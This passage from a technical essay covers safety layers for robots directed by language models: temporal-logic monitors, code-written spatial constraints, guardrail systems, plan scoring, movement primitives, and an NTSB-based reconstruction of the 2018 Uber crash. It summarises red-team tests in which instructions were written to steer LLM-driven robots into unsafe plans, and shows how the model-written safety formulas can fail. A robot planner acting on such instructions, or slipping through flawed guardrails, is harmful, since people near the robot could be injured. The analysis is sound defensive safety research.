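Park and colleagues' data support this concern. In 80 episodes of long tasks, they measured how strongly the head concentrated on the correct object early on. When one successful and one failed episode are picked at random, the successful one has the higher score 89% of the time. The head is therefore least reliable in the episodes where the model is about to fail. A separate network that identified the target from the instruction could also make mistakes, but would be less likely to make the same mistake as the model at the same time.

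KNOWS also passes the VLA's gripper commands through unchanged, so the VLA could carry a full mug across the kitchen without coming near anything and then release it above someone's foot.

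## Safe steps that add up to an unsafe plan

A safety filter checks one command at a time, so it can miss a danger that several commands create together. Primitives have the same weakness. Premise 4 of the layering argument requires each primitive to end in a state from which the next one is safe. Ending every primitive in the same resting posture meets this requirement for the robot's arm, but not for objects the robot has left behind.

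Suppose the kitchen robot puts a frying pan on the counter with the handle sticking out 20 centimetres over the floor. The pan is stable, the gripper is empty and the arm is folded, so `place` has met its contract. Two calls later, the robot drives alongside the counter. The contract for `go_to` requires 10 centimetres of clearance on each side, but the laser scanner measures clearance only at ankle height, so it misses the handle. The robot's body catches the handle and pulls the pan down.

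Suppose the robot passes 15 centimetres from a child while carrying a knife. It touches nobody and every condition of go_to holds, but the child could get cut just by reaching out.

Or suppose someone asks the robot to put a towel down, and it chooses the hob, which is still hot. The surface is flat, the towel is light and the arm hits nothing. All five premises can be true while the towel catches fire, because the argument rules out only collisions.

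A better contract for either primitive would have prevented the collision with the pan. The place primitive could require the object's whole outline to stay behind the edge of the counter, or go_to could check for obstacles up to the robot's full height. Testing the whole plan in a simulator, as PRoC3S does, should also work, because the simulator checks each later step with the pan where the plan put it.

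None of this helps with the towel, since better depth data would only confirm that the hob is flat. The towel is a semantic hazard, a danger that comes from what objects are or how people use them. The knife is only partly a semantic hazard. Engineers can require a metre of clearance for sharp loads, and go_to can measure that distance, but distance sensors can't detect sharpness, so something else has to recognise the knife.

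Learned planners often recognise a hazard but plan as if it weren't there, according to results from a benchmark of 1,350 hazardous tasks reported in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). *CAPSafe* (2026) therefore tests hazard recognition and planning separately. One of its datasets asks whether a single action is safe in its surroundings, and the other asks for a complete household plan among several hazards. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a robot that meets any of six defined hazards must fix it before continuing with its task. A robot that drove around the hazard and carried on would fail, although it would pass any collision check.

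### Rules about a whole plan

Engineers can write rules about whole plans in *linear temporal logic*. It treats a plan as a series of moments, at each of which a statement such as "the fridge is open" is true or false, and it adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

- G p ("always p") means that p is true now and at every later moment.
- F p ("eventually p") means that p is true now or at some later moment.
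- p U q ("p until q") means that q becomes true at some point, and that p is true at every moment before then.

The rule for the towel is

G ¬(on(towel, hob) ∧ hot(hob))

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". It forbids putting the towel on a hot hob and also heating a hob that has a towel on it. A condition inside place would cover only the first of these.

"You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it" is a household rule from Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. One way to translate it is

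G(open(fridge) → F ¬open(fridge))

In words, whenever the fridge is open, there must be a later moment when it is closed. The formula sets no deadline, so the robot could drive into the open door an hour later without breaking the rule. An engineer who wants to prevent that collision needs "until":

G(open(fridge) → (¬driving U ¬open(fridge)))

The robot is now forbidden to drive while the fridge door is open. This rule applies premise 4 to the fridge in one line. It also causes a problem, because a one-armed robot holding the milk can't close the door without putting the milk down first.

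Software can convert such a formula into an *automaton*, a diagram of states with arrows between them. The first fridge rule needs two states, one where the robot still has something to close and one where everything is closed, and the robot may finish only in the second. The towel rule has a state that the robot can't leave once it enters, and a monitor can block any action that would lead there.

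An "eventually" rule is harder to enforce. No single step breaks it, so the monitor can only stop the robot from declaring the task finished. If the battery runs out while the fridge is open, the monitor can't do anything about it.

### Blocking a step and planning again

Yang and colleagues built their Safety Chip around such a monitor. A designer writes the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. The planner then proposes one action at a time. If an action would break a rule, the monitor blocks it, and a language model adds an explanation to the planner's prompt.

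In one example, the robot starts in the kitchen and has to reach the toilet. It may enter the bathroom only after the living room, and the living room only after the bedroom. The planner first proposes the bathroom, then the living room after an error message explaining the violation. After a second such message, it proposes the bedroom and completes a valid route. Without the explanations, it would probably keep proposing similar actions, since blocking an action doesn't change the model's probabilities.

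The researchers tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. One set of rules concerned only the order of rooms, and the other also covered objects:

| | Runs without a violation: rooms | Runs without a violation: objects | Task success: rooms | Task success: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 38% | 30% | 90% | 94% |
| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
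| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 84% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by an expert | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Putting the rules in the prompt helped, but the planner still broke one in nearly half the runs. This approach did worse on a real Spot robot with up to ten rules per task. It avoided violations in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules, and in none with more than five. The Safety Chip avoided violations in every run and completed 98% of the tasks.

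The 100% is limited evidence of safety because Yang and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if it reached a state that the automaton forbids, and the monitor blocks exactly those states. In simulation, the monitor also read the true state of every object from the simulator. The result is useful confirmation that the software works and that the planner can still do its job, but it doesn't test whether the rules were the right ones. A rule about visiting the bedroom before the living room, for example, has little to do with danger.

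### Constraints written as code

Temporal logic is awkward for rules about space, such as keeping a robot away from a fireplace. *Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera et al., 2025) describes STPR, in which a language model instead writes a short Python function that takes a point in the room and returns True if the robot must not go there. The software samples 1,000 points from the forbidden region and adds them to the map as imaginary obstacles. A classical search then looks for a path around them, so the language model does not choose the route.

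The researchers tested STPR in a simulated house with four situations: a security camera whose view the robot must avoid, a hidden hole in the floor, a raccoon in the kitchen, and a hot fireplace. The robot had no sensors that could detect these hazards. In the camera and raccoon cases no permitted path existed, so the correct answer was to report that. STPR gave a correct answer in all ten runs of each case. The same searches without the constraints never gave a correct answer. Two OpenAI models that drew the path themselves always avoided the hole, but succeeded in at most one run in ten in the other cases.

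The search gives strong guarantees if the function is correct and sampled densely enough. The smallest language model tested, with one billion parameters, never wrote a usable function. With too few sample points, the search can accept forbidden positions, because it rejects a position only if a sampled point lies within the robot's radius. With 100 points instead of 1,000, STPR failed every run with the camera and the fireplace, where the forbidden regions are larger. Engineers could probably avoid most of the sampling errors by calling the function directly at every position the search considers.

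The search also checks only the waypoints. A local method, such as the dynamic window approach, handles the stretches between them. If that method cuts a corner, it won't avoid a hidden hole unless engineers give it the imaginary obstacles too.

Mistakes in the function itself are the hardest to notice. The fireplace prompt gives a heat intensity of 1,000, a dissipation factor of 0.5 and a safe limit of 50, and specifies a hemispherical model but not its formula. If the heat falls exponentially, 1,000 · e^(−0.5d) reaches 50 at about 6 metres. If it falls with the square of the distance, 0.5 · 1,000/d² reaches 50 at about 3.2 metres. Both functions run without an error, and the search would enforce either boundary perfectly.

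### Fitting general rules to a scene

Nobody can write a separate rule for every object in every kitchen, so *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) starts from three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. Its system, RoboGuard, works in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model separate from the planner receives the rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map that names the objects and places nearby. It doesn't receive the user's request, so the wording of a request can't make it drop a rule. It goes through the rules one by one and writes a formula for each case it finds. For example, once the robot's camera adds person_1 to the map, the model writes G ¬goto(person_1), which forbids driving to that person.

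In the second stage, engineered software checks the planner's proposal with the automaton for these formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as a plan that follows the user's wishes as far as safety permits. The algorithm they print is cruder, since it returns the plan unchanged if the automaton accepts it and otherwise replaces the whole plan with the safety formula, so one bad step also removes the good ones.

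The tests mainly used instructions written to make the robot do harm. In simulation, 92.3% of them produced an unsafe plan without RoboGuard, and 2.3% did with it. On a real wheeled robot, the rate fell from 100% to zero in 35 trials, though the true rate could be as high as about 8%. The robot completed all the harmless tasks. In an office building, 4.3% of attempts produced an unsafe plan when the model reasoned before writing its formulas in the first stage, and 12.8% did when it had to write them without reasoning.

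These formulas restrict named destinations rather than distances. A call to go_to(rack) satisfies G ¬goto(person_1) ("never go to person_1") even if the route passes 5 centimetres from that person, so the robot still needs an engineered go_to to keep its distance from people.

The formulas can also miss their own purpose. One printed example deals with a doorway that the robot shouldn't block. The model reasons that the robot must leave immediately, and writes

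G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1))

But F means eventually, not immediately. The formula also refers to the robot's latest command, not its location. If the robot drives to the doorway and then inspects something from there, its latest command is no longer goto(doorway_1), which satisfies the formula even though the robot is still at the doorway.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, found worse errors when they ran RoboGuard on 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed harmless steps with a dangerous one. When told to leave an oven on with its door open, RoboGuard's model wrote a formula that forbade switching the oven off. Another formula forbade switching off a carbon monoxide detector but allowed removing it from its outlet, and required it to end up on a closet shelf. RoboGuard let through harmful plans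 for about 9% of the instructions, each time because a formula was wrong. It handled only 16% of the instructions correctly, because it usually accepted or rejected the whole request.

The paper's system, RuleGraph, splits a request into parts and checks each in the context of the rest. If parts that are harmless alone would be dangerous together, it removes as few parts as needed to break the combination. It then writes one plan per safety rule and merges the plans step by step until a single plan satisfies every rule. RuleGraph produced no harmful plan in the 97 cases and handled 84% of them correctly. When one step handled all the rules at once, 2% of the plans were harmful and the share of correct plans fell to 67%.

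RuleGraph's weakness is that it uses a language model both to write the plan and to judge whether the plan obeys the rules. Ordinary software checks only whether the robot could physically carry out each step. Taheri and colleagues withhold the planner's justification from the judge so that it can't influence the verdict. But GPT-4o was both planner and judge in the main tests, so the judge may miss the same hazards as the planner.

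### Scoring plans and training planners

A robot can also generate several plans and pick the safest. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) had vision-language models write 12 plans for each of 15 simulated scenes, five of which had added obstacles. Engineered checks removed plans with invalid steps, unknown objects or positions the arm couldn't reach. The system then scored the rest on softer criteria, such as the distance to fragile objects and another model's rating of how sensible the plan was.

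This helped very little. For one planner, the share of scenes with a plan that was both successful and safe rose from 80% to 87% compared with taking the first plan. For two others it stayed at 87%, and for the fourth it fell from 80% to 73%. With 15 scenes, each change is a single scene. Picking the plan that did best on just one engineered check of whether each step's preconditions hold worked equally well for three planners and better for the fourth. When none of the 12 plans is safe, as happened in two scenes with the main planner, no scoring method can find a safe one. Ramesh and Huang ran the plans only symbolically, so the results don't show whether a physical arm would have hit anything.

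Scoring a whole sequence can at least help with cases like the pan. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) coordinates learned skills by the estimated probability that the complete sequence succeeds. Suppose placing the pan at the edge of the counter succeeds with probability 0.95 but leaves the next drive only a 0.5 chance of success, while placing it further back gives 0.85 and 0.9. The full sequences then succeed with probabilities of about 0.48 and 0.77, so the robot would put the pan further back. But the estimate covers only task success, and a sequence that leaves a towel on a hot hob may still count as successful.

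*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained the planner itself on four kinds of puzzle: stacking blocks, loading a ferry, moving objects with two grippers, and tightening nuts in the right order. Each came with safety rules in a formal planning language, such as never putting a block on top of a fragile one. The model was first trained on 500 solved problems of each kind, then on 500 more for which an engineered plan checker supplied the reward. A plan that broke a safety rule always received a lower reward than one that was safe but missed the goal, so the model couldn't increase its reward by breaking a rule to reach the goal.

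On 200 new problems of the same four kinds, a model with 14 billion parameters broke a safety rule in 4% of its plans after the first stage of training and 0.5% after the second. Its success rate rose from 87% to 95.5%. When the researchers rewrote the problems in ordinary language, violations rose back to 4%. The safety improvement evidently depends partly on the notation, which is a concern for a robot that takes spoken requests.

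Fan and colleagues also ran a block-stacking plan on a small robot arm. The blocks collided when the arm followed the order that broke the rule, but not when it followed the trained model's order. In this test, individually safe moves became unsafe because of their order. It isn't a fair comparison of planners, though, because the unsafe order copied the plan of a classical planner working in an older version of the language, which can't express such rules.

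Training can't guarantee that the next plan is safe. The checker that supplied the rewards can provide that assurance by inspecting finished plans, and training reduces the number of retries needed. When Fan and colleagues combined their trained model with a loop that detects errors and asks for a new plan, success rose to 97.5%, with an average of 1.16 retries per problem. The untrained model averaged 4.13 retries and still solved only a quarter of the problems.

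### Which parts of the check are engineered

Most of these systems are partly engineered and partly learned, and the guarantee depends on where the learned part sits:

| System | Where the rules come from | What checks the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip (Yang and colleagues) | A language model translates them and an expert checks them once | Engineered automaton |
| STPR (Seffo and colleagues) | A language model writes them as code that a person can read | Engineered search |
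| RoboGuard (Ravichandran and colleagues) | A language model writes them for each scene | Engineered automaton |
| RuleGraph (Taheri and colleagues) | A language model writes them for each scene | A language model |
| Plan scoring (Ramesh and Huang) | Engineers set the hard checks and a model weights the soft ones | Engineered checks, plus a model's rating |
| SafeGen-LLM (Fan and colleagues) | Engineers write them | An engineered checker, if someone runs it on the finished plan |

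An engineered automaton or search blocks any plan that breaks the rule as written, however poor the planner is. But if a language model wrote the rule, the guarantee covers only what the model wrote, which may not be the intended rule. In the Safety Chip's tests, when no expert corrected the formulas, 16% of the runs with room rules and 6% of those with object rules broke the intended rule. If a language model also judges the plan, there is only a measured error rate, not a guarantee. RuleGraph's rate of zero in 97 is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%.

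An expert can check the Safety Chip's formulas once, and that check covers every later plan. RoboGuard writes new formulas as its map changes, so nobody can check them in advance. Errors in the formulas also add up, as broken contracts do. If each formula is independently right 98% of the time, a set of ten is completely right only 82% of the time.

Engineers could reduce this risk by writing and checking templates, such as "never carry a sharp object within a metre of a person", and using the learned model only to identify which objects are sharp. The model might miss a knife, but it couldn't turn a rule into its opposite, as happened with the oven. The templates would still cover only the hazards somebody had thought of, and few engineers would think to write one about moving a carbon monoxide detector to a closet.

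## What the robot can no longer do

Someone spills milk on the worktop, and the language model directing the kitchen robot correctly identifies that the milk needs wiping up with a cloth. The robot can pick up the cloth and put it down on the milk. But none of its primitives (go_to, pick, place and stop) drags a cloth across a surface, so most of the milk stays there.

Other tasks are possible but awkward. Suppose the robot has to move 20 clean mugs from the drying rack to a shelf right beside it, and every pick and every place starts and ends with the arm folded. If unfolding and folding together take six seconds, the robot spends four minutes on them over the 40 picks and places, although it could swing the arm straight from the rack to the shelf.

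Caution also slows the robot down. Under the contract for pick, the arm may move only while nobody is within reach. Suppose a pick takes ten seconds and two people cooking nearby reach into the area at random, between them once every ten seconds on average. Only 37% of attempts finish without interruption, so the robot needs an average of 2.7 attempts per mug. If they reach in every five seconds, it needs 7.4. SafetyNet's rule-based layer similarly made a self-driving car more passive. Caution can also make whole tasks fail, as when AEGIS lowered success on long tasks with full motion.

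An engineer can solve the milk problem by writing a wipe primitive, and the mug problem by letting the place primitive start from the posture in which the pick primitive ends. The waiting is harder to remove because the rule that causes it also protects the cooks.

### How much the vocabulary matters

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how a planner's success depends on the functions it can call. They had 12 models write programs for simulated robot arms to do seven tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and fitting a peg into a hole, with 100 trials per task for each type of interface. With high-level functions, a program that lifts a red cube can get a grasp for "red cube" and move the hand there. With low-level functions, it has to find the cube in the camera image, generate possible grasps, convert them into the robot's coordinates and calculate the joint angles.

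These are six of the eight tiers they compared:

| Tier | Functions | Object positions | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact, from the simulator | One program |
| S2 | High-level | Estimated from camera data | One program |
| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | Estimated from camera data | One program |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | Estimated from camera data | One program |
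| M3 | High-level | Estimated from camera data | Repeated, with feedback |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | Estimated from camera data | Repeated, with feedback |

Average success rose at every step from S4 up to S1, but better primitives don't explain the whole rise. S1 and S2 have the same type of functions, and the gain from S2 to S1 comes from perfect perception. The step from S3 to S2 replaces low-level functions with high-level ones, but removes the usage examples at the same time. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *CodeActionBench* that the tiers mix several factors, which makes single effects hard to isolate.

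Seven of the CaP-X researchers also wrote programs with the same functions, which succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. No model matched that with a single program. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, who could run and debug their programs for as long as they liked. They needed less than a day for lifting or stacking cubes, but two to three weeks each for inserting the peg and for passing an object between two arms.

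Feedback made up for much of the missing structure. In M4, Gemini 3 Pro received the program's output and a written description of what had changed in the camera image, and could then write another program. With this feedback and low-level functions, it did better than it had with a single high-level program, and about as well as it did with high-level functions and the same feedback. But trials with feedback took longer. A cube-stacking trial averaged 20 seconds in S2 and 114 seconds in M3.

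Low-level functions also allowed behaviour that the high-level ones rule out. In the spill task, one program prompted a vision model to point at the "brown spill". If that failed, it searched the image for a "stain", and then for "brown liquid". A function that accepts a name and returns a position does not allow this. Another program rejected grasps from the side, even highly rated ones, on the assumption that a grasp from above is more reliable on a table.

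Coarse functions can make even simple movements clumsy. Fu and colleagues also connected their agent to a real robot, an AgiBot G1, whose driving functions moved it forward one metre or turned it 45 degrees. If the drying rack were 1.5 metres straight ahead, the robot would be 50 centimetres short after one step and would overshoot by the same distance after two. It could get within 9 centimetres by driving one metre diagonally left and then one metre diagonally right, but this would take it 71 centimetres off the direct line.

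Restricting a robot to a fixed set of skills probably limits it more as planners improve. In Embodied Skill Bench, a test described by Li and colleagues, skills chosen for each task raised a weak model's success rate from 11% to 63%, but restricting the strongest model to skills lowered its success rate from 92% to 61%.

### Keeping the collision check

CaP-X measures task success, not collisions, but it suggests where engineers could put a collision check. Its low-level programs still move the arm by calling a motion planner or an inverse-kinematics solver, and software of this kind can check for collisions. If one engineered function tested every arm movement, the learned planner could have free choice over perception, grasps and the order of steps without losing the collision bound.

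Fu and colleagues' system calculated joint angles and moved the arm to them without planning around obstacles. In cluttered scenes the arm often knocked over other objects, which the researchers attribute to angled grasps combined with the lack of collision-aware planning. The primitives failed to prevent these collisions because they had no collision check, not because the planner had too much freedom.

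CodeActionBench's interface has an engineered gate of this general type. The model chooses its own targets and writes its own programs, but the motion functions reject a command if planning fails. Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of a model and the software around it on 25 simulated tasks, and success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI, solved 22 of the tasks at least once in three attempts. This is decent evidence that a capable model can still complete tasks when each movement is gated, though the benchmark measures task success, not collisions.

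A collision check on joint-angle commands has less information than a pick primitive. The call pick(mug) implies that the fingers may touch the mug. A call that contains only seven joint angles implies nothing about contact, so the check must either reject every grasp or allow the hand to touch anything. Engineers could add a parameter for the object that the hand may touch, but the planner would set it and could choose the wrong object, such as a wine glass.

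Some additions to the vocabulary are harmless. Fu and colleagues built a library of nine functions that models had written repeatedly in successful programs. These functions convert coordinates, place points along a line or select a grasp from above, and none of them moves the robot. A mistake in one can still produce a wrong target, but the arm reaches that target only through the movement functions, where a check would still apply. Engineers have much more to test when an agent trains and adds new movement skills, as ELEVATE does.

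### The freezing robot

Caution restricts a robot most in a crowd. Suppose a delivery robot meets one person in a corridor 2.5 metres wide, and allows for the person drifting to either side at up to 0.5 m/s. After three seconds, the area where the person might be is 3 metres wide, so the robot treats the whole corridor as blocked.

Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named this the freezing robot problem. One response is to predict people's movements better. If the robot updates its predictions several times a second, or takes into account that most people walk straight on, the area it has to avoid shrinks.

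Trautman and Krause argued that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there. Suppose four people come towards it side by side with 60 centimetres between them, and the robot needs 70. It freezes, although people in a crowd routinely make room for each other. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting everyone's path jointly, including the robot's own, and giving a low probability to any combination of paths in which two come too close. The robot can then choose a path expecting somebody to step aside.

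Trautman, Krause and two other researchers later tested this in 488 runs through human crowds (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2015). The cooperative planner did about as well as human operators at densities of nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A planner based on the dynamic window approach was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

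People may not step aside, which is why RHINO's developers concluded that safety must not depend on cooperation. A planner can still predict that people will cooperate, provided it uses the prediction only to choose the route and an engineered rule beneath it requires the robot to be able to stop in time. The rule doesn't require the whole path to be clear, so the robot can edge forward and wait for a gap.

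Even that rule can freeze a robot, depending on how fast engineers assume people move. The delivery robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 32 centimetres before it begins to brake. If people stand 30 centimetres away, the robot may never move. If engineers assume that people in a dense crowd move at no more than 0.5 m/s, the robot's speed limit rises to 0.31 m/s. The robot can then get through, but the guarantee no longer covers someone who breaks into a run.

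### Modules and end-to-end models

With end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into movement, a developer who wants a robot to insert pegs can record demonstrations instead of spending weeks on a program. The other argument for these models is that contact tasks, such as fitting a peg into a hole, take many small corrections based on what the robot sees and feels. Fu and colleagues themselves call programs brittle for insertion and pouring. Their best-developed agent, which combined programs from three models, succeeded in 97 to 100% of trials at lifting cubes, stacking them and wiping up the spill, but it never inserted the peg.

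Some robots also need a learned low-level controller. Anthropic found that frontier models couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained movement policy, although at its best a chat model could write tools that slowly walked a four-legged robot through a maze.

The classic evidence for modules comes from navigation. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2023) had robots search for objects in six unfamiliar homes. A modular system succeeded in 90% of runs. It used learned components to recognise objects and decide where to explore, but built a map and planned its routes conventionally. A classical system without the learned exploration succeeded in 80%. An end-to-end network fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in the homes, mainly because real camera images looked different from the simulated ones. This result is weak evidence about current VLAs,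 because they learn from large collections of real robot data.

More recent comparisons of programs with VLAs are easy to misread because a flaw in the benchmark may lower the VLAs' scores. LIBERO-PRO changes the tasks in LIBERO, for example by asking for a different object in the same scene. Fu and colleagues report success rates of 14–18% for their coding agent on these changed instructions, and at most 1% for the VLA π0.5. But Li and colleagues report that the developers of another system, RoboDuo, found that LIBERO-PRO's released code reads the instruction from the name of the task file, which doesn't change with the task. A VLA tested this way is given the old instruction but scored on the new one. With the correct instructions, RoboDuo's version of π0.5 scored between 11% and 61%, depending on the group of tasks.

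The CaP-X agent's apparent advantage therefore disappears, and Li and colleagues rank its 16% average below the corrected results for π0.5. When Fu and colleagues swapped the objects' positions instead, π0.5 again did slightly better, averaging 25% against the agent's 20%. Newer coding agents do better on the changed instructions. ASPIRE reached 67% and Encore 96%, which is above the corrected VLA scores on average, although the tests differ in detail.

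Modules add little on familiar tasks. In standard LIBERO, a VLA succeeded in 97% of runs, and Harness VLA, in which a language model calls a VLA as one of its tools, succeeded in 96%. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes positions and instructions, Harness VLA succeeded in 82% of runs, while its VLA alone succeeded in only 50%. So adding a planner helps most when the task differs from the training data. The choice of planner also matters, because replacing Claude Code with GPT-6 Astra raised Harness VLA's success rate on LIBERO-PRO from 82% to 93%.

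The argument that engineered primitives cannot handle contact tasks has also weakened. ASPIRE fitted nuts onto pegs in 9% of simulated runs with Claude Opus 4.6 as its planner and in 98% with Opus 5, using the same robot functions. The functions were already sufficient for this task, but the earlier model could not use them reliably.

In another test, the interface did limit the robot. Using FORCA, a system that gives programs access to force measurements, a robot opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all ten trials of each. Without the force data, the same model with the same skills opened the drawer four times and turned the handle once. When a modular robot fails at a contact task, engineers should therefore check what sensor data the planner receives before concluding that the task needs an end-to-end model.

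Nearly all these figures measure task completion. One exception comes from SafeLIBERO, where SafeHarness left obstacles undisturbed in 91.9% of episodes, compared with 17.1% for π0.5. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to safety checks in the software around the model, rather than to the use of programs itself.

### Primitives that a model can shape

Engineers can also widen the vocabulary without handing over the motors, by giving a primitive parameters that change the shape of the movement. Dai, Christie and colleagues, in *Language Movement Primitives*, have a vision-language model set the parameters of a dynamic movement primitive, which combines a damped spring with a path-shaping term f. Here f comes from the model instead of a demonstration. The model picks a row of weights wᵢ for each direction of movement, and the software calculates

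f = z · (Σ wᵢψᵢ) / (Σ ψᵢ)

Each ψᵢ is a bump centred on one moment of the movement, so wᵢ sets how hard f pushes around that moment. The factor z falls from 1 to almost 0 near the end, so the spring brings the hand to the goal. Weights that push upward in the middle of the movement lift the hand over a bowl. Weights that alternate between left and right would make it wipe up the milk.

Across 31 real tabletop tasks, the system succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 35% for the best competing method. The abstract reports 65%, but that figure includes up to three retries, each after a person told the robot what it had done wrong.

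The equation still has no term for obstacles, so if the model picks weights that swing the hand through a row of glasses, the hand will follow that path. Engineers could add a bound, though. Since f is an average of the weights multiplied by at most 1, it can never exceed the largest weight W. If they also set the spring constants so that b = a/4, the spring doesn't overshoot, and f can move the hand at most

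W/(ab)

away from its path without f, which is a straight line if the hand starts at rest. With a = 20, b = 5 and a cap of 20 on the weights, that is 20 centimetres in each direction, whatever the model chooses. Software could refuse any movement with an obstacle inside that region. It could also calculate the exact path before the hand moves and check only that, which would cause fewer needless refusals.

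*Learned primitives* are harder to bound. In *ROBOCODE*, Peng, Amarsaikhan and Soltani (2026) extracted 32 movement patterns from 4,620 demonstrations of five simulated tasks, such as pushing and stacking cubes. A separate network for each task mixes the patterns into the next 16 motion commands, and the robot carries out eight before the network computes new ones. The system succeeded in 75.6% of runs, compared with 68.8% for ACT, an established end-to-end method of similar size. All the methods received the objects' exact positions, so the runs didn't test the effect of perception errors.

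Reusing patterns across tasks makes training more efficient, but it doesn't give a pattern defined conditions of use or a guaranteed result. Each pattern describes small movements relative to the hand's current position, so the same pattern can end in free air or hit a wine glass. Engineers also can't test every mixture of patterns, because there would be 4.3 billion combinations even if the network could only switch each pattern on or off. They would have to put a safety filter on the motion commands, as they would for a VLA.

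## When sensing or the fallback fails

Every check described so far, from contract conditions to safety-filter limits, relies on sensor data, and most end with the robot braking or standing still. They therefore depend on premises 3 and 5 of the layering argument, correct sensing and a harmless fallback. The most detailed evidence of how these two fail comes from two self-driving car accidents that investigators have reconstructed to a fraction of a second. Neither car had a language model calling primitives, but engineers had specified each car's emergency response in advance, and a kitchen robot could fail in the same ways.

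### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's log shows how its software classified her:

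| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
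| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and gentle slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel |

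The sensors detected her from over 100 metres away, but the software failed to predict where she would go. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted her path from how objects of that class usually move, which for bicycles is along their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, the engineers hadn't designed it to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators regularly encountered people crossing that way.

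The braking rules made things worse. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it braked as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. If the collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car only gently.

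Removing the one-second delay would have helped little. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with deceleration increasing at the system's limit of 5 m/s³, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h, by a rough calculation from the logged speeds. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

A layer that braked regardless of how the object was classified might have stopped the car in time. When the lidar, the car's laser scanner, detected an unknown object partly in the lane, the car was about 28 metres away, and the road surface allowed braking at about 9 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the car would have needed about 25 metres to stop. But a layer that brakes fully for anything in the lane would also brake fully for a plastic bag, and the driver behind may not react in time. Other vehicles had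 already hit Uber's test cars from behind 25 times in about 18 months, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of those crashes followed hard braking.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The software didn't alert her when it began to withhold braking. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, so a supervisor is a weak fallback.

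The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated what the factory system would have done in 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but in the 17 cases it slowed the car enough for her to walk clear.

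Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The 20 variations weren't a random sample, so 17 out of 20 isn't a probability. But the independent evidence is consistent with Volvo's result. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

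Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for switching the factory system off. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so the two could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands. By December 2018, Uber had fixed both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing on a priority rule with Volvo, so both systems could run together. The factory system could have been the independent layer that premise 3 needed, but it was off because nobody had yet done this work.

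### San Francisco, 2023

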